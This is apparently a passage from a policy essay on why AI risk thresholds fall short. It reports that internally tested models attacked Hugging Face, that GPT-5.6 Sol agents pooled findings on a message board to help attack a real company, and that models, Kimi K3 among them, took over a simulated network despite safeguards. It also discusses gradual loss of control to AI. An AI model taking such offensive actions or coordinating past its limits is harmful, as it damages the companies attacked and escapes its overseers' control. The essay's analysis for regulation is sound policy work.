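The July attack shows one weakness of these thresholds. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the company had not given that rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Those models were also still in internal testing, which rules about public release don't cover, and the one behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

Evaluators who test one agent at a time could also underestimate what a group of agents can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulation, but some of its agents helped attack a real company by using what other agents had found. Testing the model on its own would not have shown what it could do with access to a message board. Karnofsky's argument about many copies of an ordinary mind raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

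A limit on training also does not cover the computing power used to run a model. OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the incident at Hugging Face, and AISI's tests suggest that models get further into a network with more computing power. A model can therefore become more dangerous without further training. Developers can also improve a model after evaluators have tested it. The later version of Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" twice as often as the first.

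Safeguards at one company don't restrain another company's model. Kimi K3 completely took over "The Last Ones" only about three months after the first complete takeover, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A threshold for action would therefore have to require defences before open-weight models catch up.

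Tests of dangerous skills would also miss the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country might hand most of its decisions to models that fall below every threshold for weapons and hacking. The EU comes closest to measuring this, because the Commission can consider how many people and businesses use a model when deciding whether to label it a systemic risk. However, the number of users is a weak measure of dependence.

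In biology, the best evidence about a model's risks may arrive too late to help. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Regulators who wait for such a trial before deciding whether a model is too dangerous will often have results only for older models.
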